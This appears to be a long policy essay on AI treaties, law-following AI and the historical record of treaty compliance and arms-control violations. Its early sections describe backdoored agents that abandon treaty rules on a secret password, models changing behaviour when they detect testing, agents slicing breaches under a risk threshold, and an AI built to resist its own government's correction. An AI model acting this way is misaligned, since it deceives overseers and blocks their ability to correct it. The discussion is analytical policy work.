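The argument about concentrated power is that if AI systems could do most of the work of a coup, a head of state or a company's leadership could attempt one with far fewer accomplices. Rulers have always needed other people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders. Many of them may refuse, and any of them may reveal the plan.

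A plot is much harder to keep secret when it needs more people. If it needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, it has about a 0.6% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 60%.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why AI agents may be more likely than human officials to help a government break the law. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law wouldn't share a human official's moral objections. It would also be less likely to leak information and would have no reason to fear prison or losing its job. The article cites experiments in which people asked humans and machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied much more often.

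If the plotters had access to the AI's training, they could secretly make it loyal to one person, so that it served the government normally until that person gave the signal. A faction might also have sole use of a powerful system for long enough to overwhelm everyone else with cyberattacks or propaganda.

If this argument is right, treaties would also become less reliable. Whistleblowers and interviews, which are among the few ways to check for a secret AI project without much preparation, become less useful as governments replace staff with AI. A government that no longer answered to its courts or legislature would also be free of the domestic pressures that lead states to keep their agreements.

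### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed law-following AI as a partial remedy. Such a system would be loyal to the person or body it works for, but refuse orders that break the law. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, they want a general motivation to obey the law to be one of the system's basic drives, rather than having engineers write in each law separately. They want this especially for systems that do the work of government officials.

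An AI system that follows the law would refuse to help with a coup, like a soldier who refuses to fire on parliament. Copies of one model might fill thousands of posts, so they could all refuse at once. But they could also all make the same mistake, whereas a human bureaucracy usually includes some people who disagree.

People who seize power unlawfully often offer legal arguments for it. A president might declare an emergency, replace the judges who object and order the AI to obey the new court. The AI would then have to decide which court was lawful. If the president had enough support to change the constitution by the proper procedure, a law-following AI would presumably comply with the change.

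Law-following AI therefore requires trusting the people who make and interpret the law, and the engineers who train the system, instead of the person giving orders. It also requires the government to want such a system, and the Pentagon has already clashed with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its AI.

### How an agent would read a treaty

Treaty-following AI applies the same idea to international agreements. A state would design its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse any order that would break a particular treaty. This would help with the commitment problem that comes with a shift in power.

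Take an agreement between two states not to use AI agents to break into each other's electricity networks. An intelligence officer orders an agent to list the weak points in the other country's grid. *Treaty-Following AI* describes how a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it acts, might handle such an order:

1. The agent looks for possible conflicts with the treaty, both in the goal and in the steps it plans to take. Studying public maps is probably fine, but scanning the grid's computers might not be.
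2. It finds the clause that may apply and considers the plausible readings. "Break into" might or might not cover a scan.
3. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent can turn to other international law or to the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty. It then ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
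5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another course, such as using only the public maps. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The fourth step could let many breaches through when states use agents in large numbers. If the treaty allowed each action a 5% risk of being a breach, agents could take 1,000 actions that each had a 4% risk. Every action would be allowed, but about 40 would probably break the treaty. Unless the treaty also limited the total risk, a government could exploit the wording in this way without giving any order that its agents would refuse.

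AI systems already argue points of international law fairly well. In the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case between states, judges gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores. They found the submissions well organised but weaker on legal analysis. Newer models are probably better at the analysis.

It is harder to know whether an agent's written reasoning is what led to its decision. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested AI models, the models could describe the correct method for finding a rule of customary international law, which comes from the consistent practice of states, but they had instead searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits. An agent might likewise produce a respectable legal argument for whatever its government wanted.

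### Certifying the agent and checking what runs

Before a rival relied on such an agent, someone would have to certify that it followed the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that models from both private companies and governments would be suspect, since either could give them hidden instructions or train them to favour one side.

A company that certified a government's agents might depend on that government for contracts. If the government certified its own agents, the other state would still have to trust it, which the certificate was meant to make unnecessary. A joint body with experts from both states would be more convincing, but it would need to examine systems that do military and intelligence work, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

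Even with full access, the experts couldn't rely on tests alone. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A government could also train an agent to stop following the treaty whenever it received a secret password. A password of eight random letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so testers would be very unlikely to guess it.

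The other state must then check that the certified agent is the one in use. Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with that of the model running in the data centre, using secure chips or network taps like those proposed for monitoring compute. They would also have to check the agent's standing instructions and tools, because an unchanged model may behave very differently with new ones. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing these instructions, but acknowledges that the parties would still have to verify that deployed agents used them.

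Inspectors can match fingerprints only on the machines they can reach. If the certified agent refused to scan the grid, the officer could give the job to an uncertified agent in another ministry, or to a human hacker. Treaty-following AI makes checking easier where it is used, since inspectors can examine one program instead of following millions of decisions. They still have to trust that the state has declared all its agents, which is much like trusting that it has declared all its chips.

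A state might also replace the agent after it had become powerful. Delaney mentions a possible safeguard, which is for the United States to write into its AI's governing principles that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. That would make the promise much harder to break, but the AI would then resist its own government's efforts to change it, and the government might be unable to correct a dangerous flaw.

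## Whether treaties change what states do

Henkin observed that states keep nearly all their promises. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. If so, the fact that states keep their promises is little evidence that treaties change what they do. Researchers can test part of this dispute statistically by comparing what states did under a treaty with an estimate of what they would have done without it.

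Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led the widest search for such comparisons. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, and published their results in 2022. Only 82 of the studies reported enough detail to combine. The team analysed 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' interview *Do International Treaties Work?*.

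The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to torture. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted each result to a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. An improvement of 10 points has a Z of 2 if the standard error is 5, but only 0.5 if it is 20. The combined scores therefore show how clearly researchers detected an effect, but are a poorer guide to its size.

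Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Studies also linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less child labour and easier migration, two of the largest social benefits the team found.

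The team had planned in its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, to compare policy fields, enforcement and the number of parties, so it is less likely to have tried many comparisons and kept the striking ones. But a result that isn't significant may only mean that the evidence is thin. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or lacked rigorous study.

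### What the review found about enforcement

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design associated with larger effects. Enforcement here means provisions for penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

That sounds like strong advice for anyone drafting an AI treaty, but it rests on very few cases. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives these counts:

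| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Consistent intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental, so the comparison can't separate the effect of penalties from other differences between those two treaties and the rest. Security treaties were only some of the 28 in the last row, and none of them had penalties. The review is therefore weak evidence that security treaties fail, and it has no example of penalties improving one.

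Oversight in these treaties is often much lighter than the inspections in the MIRI draft, so the finding about oversight and transparency may be weaker evidence against plans that depend on verification than it first appears. Members of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, report on their own progress every five years. 31 of the 33 treaties also had no penalties, so exposing a violation usually led to no formal punishment. The finding fits the earlier calculation, in which detection deters cheating only if it has bad consequences for the cheater.

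Nautilus reported that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement. One possible reason is that trading partners can punish each other without a court, by raising their own tariffs again. A government that tortures its citizens harms nobody who could easily retaliate in kind. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be more like a trade deal in that each side's restraint would depend on the other's, but it would differ from one if a single breach could win the contest.

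The review also suggests that smaller groups negotiate more effective treaties. Poirier and Hoffman think large groups may weaken the text by trying to satisfy everybody, which is roughly what happened to the autonomous weapons text in Geneva. Poirier told Nautilus that groups of fewer than about five countries seemed to do better, but that such countries may already be like-minded, which the United States and China hardly are.

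### Why signatories look better than they are

Comparing states that joined a treaty with states that stayed out can badly mislead researchers. Suppose there are 100 states, and a treaty forbids its signatories to restrict payments abroad. Fifty states favour free markets and restrict payments in 20% of years. The other 50 restrict them in 80% of years. The treaty changes no state's behaviour, but 40 of the free-market states sign it and only 10 of the others do. Signatories will then restrict payments in 32% of years and non-signatories in 68%, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the treaty reduced restrictions by 36 percentage points.

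A researcher who can measure how much each state favours free markets can correct for that part of the selection effect by comparing states with similar views. But some of what leads a government to sign, such as its real intentions, doesn't appear in any dataset.

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns a promise much like the one in the example. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the Fund has no direct penalty for countries that refuse to make it.

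In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries restricted payments in 26% of the years observed if they had accepted the IMF's Article VIII, and in 76% if they had not. In 2000, Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, and estimated that the commitment itself made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that governments kept the commitment to protect their reputation with investors.

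Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that controlling for measurable differences was enough. The IMF usually urges a country to accept Article VIII once the country has lifted most of its restrictions. Among countries that signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. During those years, they already behaved much like signatories.

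Von Stein therefore built a model with separate equations for which countries sign, how signatories behave, and how non-signatories behave. The model allows the unexplained parts of signing and later behaviour to be correlated. For example, if a country signs although its economy makes this unlikely, and then restricts payments less than its economy would predict, an unmeasured factor such as its leaders' belief in open markets may explain both. Among signatories, von Stein found a clear correlation of this kind, of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1.

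With this correction, the commitment made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, and after that the effect almost disappeared. Von Stein concluded that unmeasured selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect estimated by the standard model, depending on how long ago a country had lifted its restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain those that join. A government that sincerely intends to keep its promise may still be tempted to break it in a later crisis. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the change before signature.

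Simmons and Hopkins also found that one of the model's variables predicted signature almost perfectly, which prevents this kind of model from producing reliable estimates. When they removed the correction for unmeasured selection and changed nothing else, the estimated effect for countries that had restricted payments within the past year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time.

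Simmons and Hopkins then used a different method, matching, to pair countries that signed with countries that did not. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over four years and seemed about equally likely to sign. The matching also took into account two signs of political will: whether a country had opened itself to foreign capital and whether it had joined the world trade system. Simmons and Hopkins found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the commitment made restrictions 24.2 percentage points less likely (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

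Matching can't correct for factors that researchers don't measure, so von Stein's original worry remains. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the same case with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes looser assumptions about them. They concluded that Article VIII both screened and constrained countries, so each side was partly right. They found that the constraining effect was smaller than Simmons had first estimated but lasted longer.

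This is reasonably good evidence that a promise with no formal penalty can change what some governments do. But countries that had accepted Article VIII still restricted payments in about one year out of four, which von Stein counts as non-compliance. If members broke a treaty on superintelligence that often, it would be close to worthless.

Screening could be valuable between rivals, though. Von Stein suggests that investors learn something from a government's decision to join a treaty because the entry requirements deter governments that don't intend to comply. If the United States and China each had to open their data centres to inspectors before an AI agreement took effect, a government that planned to cheat would have more reason to stay out. Each government would therefore learn something about the other's intentions from its decision to join, even if the treaty didn't change what either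 did afterwards.

Selection also makes one of the Hoffman team's findings harder to interpret. Democracy Without Borders reported that treaties' effects were largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. The team took this as evidence that treaties work more through the attention and social pressure surrounding negotiations than through law. That may be right, but if states often change their behavior shortly before they sign, as they did with Article VIII, some of the early effect may have other causes.

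### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a harder test than Article VIII, because a government that breaks them rarely loses money or security as a result. In 2002, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years, in areas such as torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified the treaties often had no better records than countries that had not, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification might relieve the pressure on a government to improve, because the government gets credit for signing and nobody checks what it does next.

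Later research is mixed but mostly discouraging. Reinbold (2019), in *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, sums up two decades of studies, which generally found that treaties had no significant effect. The significant effects they did find were harmful almost as often as beneficial. The treaty on women's rights usually seems to help, while the Convention against Torture usually seems to do harm.

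Promising not to torture is unlikely to cause torture. Repressive governments may be more willing to sign a treaty when they expect no penalty, which would make the treaty look harmful even if it had no effect. A treaty that encourages people to report abuses could also raise the number of known cases without raising the actual number. Chilton and Posner warn of the opposite error, that features of the data may lead researchers to mistakenly credit treaties with improvements.

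Reinbold used a stronger design to study the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Almost every country has joined the convention, leaving hardly any non-members for comparison, so Reinbold compared poorer countries that adopted it in 1990 with others that waited until 1993 or later. For each early adopter, Reinbold used a program to construct a "synthetic control", a weighted average of several late adopters that resembled the real country in the late 1980s. If the country and its synthetic control were alike before 1990 and then diverged, the convention might be the reason.

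Vaccination rates rose about 4–5% more in the early adopters over the first three years. Deaths of infants and young children fell by roughly one or two more per 1,000 births, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ministries can raise vaccination rates fairly quickly with outside help, whereas child mortality also depends on nutrition, sanitation and many other factors. Djibouti raised its coverage for four vaccines from about 25% to at least 63% between 1999 and 2003, while its child mortality fell by only about 8%.

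Reinbold also tried three more common methods on the same question, and none found a consistent effect. Such comparisons can be fragile. For one vaccine, one of these methods, a type of matching, paired 25 of 42 early adopters with Turkey. The synthetic twins are preferable because they drew on a wider range of countries, but one positive result out of four methods still calls for caution. World leaders also held a summit on children in 1990, so governments that adopted the convention that year may have had other reasons to vaccinate more.

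The Hoffman team, by contrast, found that this convention had the most harmful effects of any treaty they examined, including more child labour, and that it did not improve health. If most of the studies in a review handle selection badly, adding more of the same kind makes the average more precise but not more accurate.

### An agreement between two rivals

Hoffman's team included only treaties with more than two countries, which leaves out any bilateral agreement between the United States and China and the many Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow. The closest comparison of several agreements between rivals is Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which examines 22 agreements between adversaries since the end of the First World War. Lippert asks how their success depended on four conditions, including whether great-power rivals took part and whether the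 agreement set national limits. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations and an average of fewer than one and a half agreements for each.

More sophisticated statistics can't do much to make up for so few cases. With between 42 and 47 pairs of countries, Simmons and Hopkins got a confidence interval 39 points wide. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a similar study with a tenth as many pairs would have an interval more than 120 points wide and could easily fail to distinguish a very effective treaty from a harmful one.

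The studies also measure averages, which matter less for AI than for trade. If a treaty makes each of 100 governments 20 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, about 20 fewer will do so, and everybody gains something. The same effect on two governments could lower each one's chance of secretly building a dangerous system from 50% to 30%, but the chance that at least one of them builds it would still be 51%, assuming they decide independently.

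The statistics give some reason not to rely on a signature alone, and to check how each state behaved in the years before it signed. They can't show whether the United States and China would comply with a demanding agreement on a technology that both consider decisive, because there is only one such pair of states and no similar pair without a treaty to compare it with.

Historians could better judge whether older treaties changed what states did if they collected the procurement plans and budgets each side drew up before negotiations began. These are the best evidence of what each side would have built without a treaty. Historians would also need to collect these records for failed negotiations, because a dataset of only signed treaties can't show what rivals do when they come close to an agreement and don't reach one.

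Governments could prepare for an AI agreement in the same way. Before signing, each could give a neutral body a sealed list of the data centres and training runs it plans for the next three years. Each would have a motive to exaggerate its plans so that ordinary behaviour later looked like restraint, but inspectors could check the lists against chip orders and electricity contracts. If the states also agreed to phase in inspections, they could randomly choose which half of the declared sites to inspect in the first six months. Any difference in unreported activity between the two halves would then be due to inspection rather than to how the sites were chosen, provided that later visits could reconstruct what had happened at the remaining sites.

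## How states have broken, kept and left arms control treaties

Arms control is the closest precedent for an AI treaty, because hostile states have promised to hold back weapons that they thought might decide a war. There are too few such treaties for good statistics, but five violations are documented well enough to show roughly when each began, who noticed and what happened next.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

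The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspections. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Richard Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969 and signed the convention in April 1972. The convention took effect in March 1975.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty. Around the time Nixon ended the American programme, Soviet leaders set up a large new one to exploit advances in genetics (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 facilities in testimony published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran them.

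The first sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk. A Russian magazine reported it that November, but officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened.

The United States formally accused Moscow in 1984, but an outbreak in one city couldn't reveal the size of the programme, which defectors later disclosed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, reached Britain in 1989, and Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, followed him to the West in 1992. *Nuclear blindness* reports that nearly ten years later, Western experts still hadn't got into the Defence Ministry's own facilities.

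Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the United States spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call this a horrendous mistake that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. But Leitenberg concluded in his testimony, based on interviews with Soviet officials, that the hints had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Without inspections, Moscow had no good way to confirm that the American programme had ended.

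### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. It apparently chose the site for convenience, and the radar would have been of little use for missile defence (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

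A radar that size is hard to hide from satellites. The United States brought it up with Moscow in 1983, and Soviet officials answered that it tracked objects in space. In 1987 they let three members of Congress visit the site, and the visitors doubted that explanation. Soviet officials also accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain, a complaint that Podvig and Woolf think had some technical merit.

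In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. Dodge credits political change in Moscow, but its effect is hard to separate from that of US pressure. Gorbachev wanted the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and American officials had told him they couldn't conclude it until he dealt with the radar. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, give some credit to both causes. They think that American resolve outlasted Soviet resolve, but that Moscow might have held out longer under another leader.

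Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Biopreparat continued its secret biological weapons program in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Satellites could photograph the radar, but their images couldn't show whether a laboratory was developing weapons or vaccines.

### North Korea's nuclear programme

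North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. It didn't let the International Atomic Energy Agency carry out full inspections until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples contradicted its claim that it had separated plutonium only once.

North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites to inspectors and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building. But it also secretly began to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After US officials confronted it in October 2002, it expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

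Inspectors had detected North Korea's first breach fourteen years before that test. But other governments had no response that they were willing to carry out and that North Korea feared more than giving up its weapons. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be that North Korea had more at stake than those governments did. Kim Jong Il believed that his regime's survival depended on the programme, and he compromised only temporarily, under military threat.

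### Russia's missile under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both sides destroyed theirs by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001.

Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, writes in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that Russia probably began secret work on the 9M729, a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by the mid-2000s. Flight tests started in 2008. The treaty let either side test sea-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, and the United States believed Russia had used such a launcher to test the 9M729 to a range forbidden for ground-launched missiles. Russia then tested it from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could look legal by itself, but using the same missile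 for both broke the treaty.

The United States complained privately in May 2013 and publicly in 2014, but didn't name the missile until late 2017. It never released its evidence to Russia or the public. Podvig and Woolf write that the evidence is "by all indications" convincing, but they think that making the accusations piecemeal made a settlement harder. Russia denied the accusations and made its own about American drones and missile launchers.

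The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. This was a strange way to penalize Russia, because it made the Russian missile that had broken the treaty legal. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that would also have broken the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* points out.

### Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

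Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It had to declare its chemical weapons and let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversee their destruction. Other countries destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria declared, and inspectors verified the destruction of 27 production facilities.

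Inspectors soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. By late 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the OPCW (2024). A year later, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) reported that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had identified remained open. Syria's government had also attacked civilians with sarin in 2017. The United States launched air strikes after that attack and again after a chlorine attack in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

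Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad. In May 2026, with the new government's help, they discovered a cache that included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). That August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs from the cache, the first such destruction since 2014, the Syrian state news agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

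Assad had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. The new authorities are cooperating with inspectors but have told them that they don't know what their predecessors left out, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

### How long detection took

Times in the table run from the start of each breach, or from the date the rule began to apply if that was later. Several starting dates are estimates.

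| Breach | How others found out | Time to detection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | An accident, then defectors | 4 years to the first sign, about 14 to an insider's account | Denials until 1992, and doubts long afterwards |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | About 3 years | Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it 6 years later |
| North Korean plutonium | Inspectors' samples | Months after inspections began, but 7 years after it joined the NPT | Freeze in 1994, withdrawal in 2003, bomb test in 2006 |
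| North Korean uranium | US intelligence | Perhaps 5 years | The freeze collapsed |
| Russian INF missile | US intelligence | 5 years from the first flight test to a private complaint | US withdrawal 6 years later |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Inspectors' doubts, then a new government | About a year to serious doubts, more than 12 to the weapons | Air strikes and lost voting rights, then destruction under the new government |

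These delays would be very long for AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. A secret project that started out much too small to be dangerous might become dangerous in that time.

In the repeated game from earlier, a delay of *n* years means that restraint holds only when *w*ⁿ ≥ 0.5, where *w* is now the weight on the next year. With a delay of five years, *w* has to be at least 0.87, and with twelve years at least 0.94. Even a perfectly patient state gives the next year that much weight only if the yearly chance of somebody winning the race for good is below about 13% for the five-year delay and 6% for the twelve-year delay. Anyone who expects transformative AI within a decade would probably put the chance higher than that.

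But the table doesn't predict how well states would keep an AI treaty. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and inspections under the INF Treaty had ended before Russia tested its missile. In North Korea, inspectors who could take samples found a discrepancy within months. Permanent inspectors under an AI treaty might do as well at declared sites, but they wouldn't help much with hidden ones.

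Faster detection would also not shorten the second delay, between finding a breach and ending it. No violator in the table returned to full compliance within a year of being accused. The Soviet Union took six years to give up even a radar of little value.

### Why nobody can calculate a violation rate

Nobody can use the known violations to estimate what share of arms control promises states break, because successful cheating stays hidden. The Soviet biological weapons programme might well look like compliance today if an accident and two defectors had not exposed it. Five known cases would imply ten in total if half of all secret breaches eventually come to light, but 25 if only one in five does.

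It is just as uncertain which countries to count when calculating a violation rate. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members, so the Soviet breach is a violation by about 0.5% of them, or by one of the two superpowers. The second figure seems more relevant to an AI agreement between the United States and China, but a single case is not enough to establish a rate.

Published lists of violations don't solve this, since researchers often choose cases because something went wrong. Koch and colleagues studied four violations, and only one ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance. They acknowledge that their sample may be skewed, but they think treaties nobody has violated are rare.

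Much of the remaining evidence comes from governments with a stake in the findings. The US State Department reports each year on whether the United States and other countries keep their arms control commitments. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 report, which appeared while the Trump administration was leaving treaties or threatening to. The report found the United States fully compliant but didn't cover the Iran nuclear deal, which the administration had abandoned. It said that Russia had carried out nuclear experiments with an explosive yield, but also that the United States did not know how many, "if any", had taken place in 2019. The supporting details were in a classified annex.

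An accusation that a state has broken a treaty can be true even when the accuser benefits from making it. The Reagan administration publicised the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk shortly after announcing a missile defence plan that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and the accusation helped it answer critics of the plan. But the Soviet foreign minister later admitted that the radar was a clear violation. By contrast, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

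Official reports can also miss violations or leave them out. From 2010 to 2013 the State Department wrote that no INF issues had been raised, although Russia had been testing the missile since 2008. That wording could be accurate even if American analysts already suspected a violation, as long as nobody had raised the issue with Russia.

International inspectors are less partial, and were the first to identify the problems in North Korea and Syria. Governments still dispute their findings when it suits them. After the 2026 discovery in Syria, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

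### Promises that states kept

The United States and the Soviet Union once had about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads, respectively. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each. START, signed in 1991, cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half, and both countries completed further cuts under its successor, New START, by 2018. Ford, who is otherwise harshly critical of Moscow's record, says Russia consistently complied with its strategic arms treaties up to 2020.

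That record slightly overstates compliance. START forbade either side to put more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different to inspectors, but the RS-24 didn't, so the two governments agreed that Russia would mark its container with a red-painted box. Podvig and Woolf say that the change would normally have counted as a violation, arguably an important one, but that Washington seems to have decided for political reasons not to pursue it.

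It's harder to say how far the treaties caused the cuts. According to Woolf's *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026), relations improved, both countries decided they needed fewer weapons, and they wrote the lower numbers into treaties. This is close to the objection that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. George W. Bush, for instance, meant to reduce American forces without a treaty and signed one in 2002 only because Russia insisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). But Russia's insistence suggests that it saw some value in a written promise. Inspections also showed each side what weapons the other still had, which would have been harder to learn through goodwill alone.

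The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, both joined in 1997. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, which strictly speaking put them in breach, but Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. By then, all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes declared worldwide had been destroyed.

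Russia had destroyed only the chemical weapons it declared, however. In March 2018, less than six months after that destruction was finished, Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain, and the US State Department concluded that Russia still had an undeclared programme. A small hidden stock can kill individuals but can't replace tens of thousands of tonnes in a war, so the treaty removed most of the military danger even though Russia cheated. Whether an AI treaty could still work if some computing power stayed hidden depends on how much is needed to build a dangerous system.

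Nuclear weapons have also spread much less than many people feared. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Almost all states belong to the NPT, and North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb.

This is partly because some countries that wanted nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. Allies such as Germany and Japan also had less reason to build their own weapons because the United States had promised to defend them. But the treaty may also have helped, because inspections let a government with no plans for a bomb prove it to its neighbours, some of which might otherwise have started programmes out of fear.

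### Leaving openly

States have also ended restraint without hiding anything:

| Agreement | Who left | When | What the other side was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | United States | 2002 | Russia was complying |
| Iran nuclear deal | United States | May 2018 | Iran was complying |
| Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights | United States, then Russia | November 2020 and December 2021 | Washington accused Russia of violations |
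| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | December 2025 to February 2026 | Russia, the neighbour they feared, had never joined |

In Perkovich's summary, Russia tends to cheat on treaties and the United States tends to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for a government with no opposition parties or free press to expose it. Part of this contrast may reflect how cases were selected. Podvig and Woolf, for example, chose only cases in which the United States was the accuser.

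Leaving an agreement can do as much damage as cheating on it. The Iran deal gave inspectors extensive access. After the United States left and restored sanctions, Iran expanded its nuclear programme, and Perkovich writes that it came much closer to being able to build a weapon. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran, alongside Israel, in February 2026. Critics of the deal argue that its main limits would eventually have expired, so it might only have postponed the problem.

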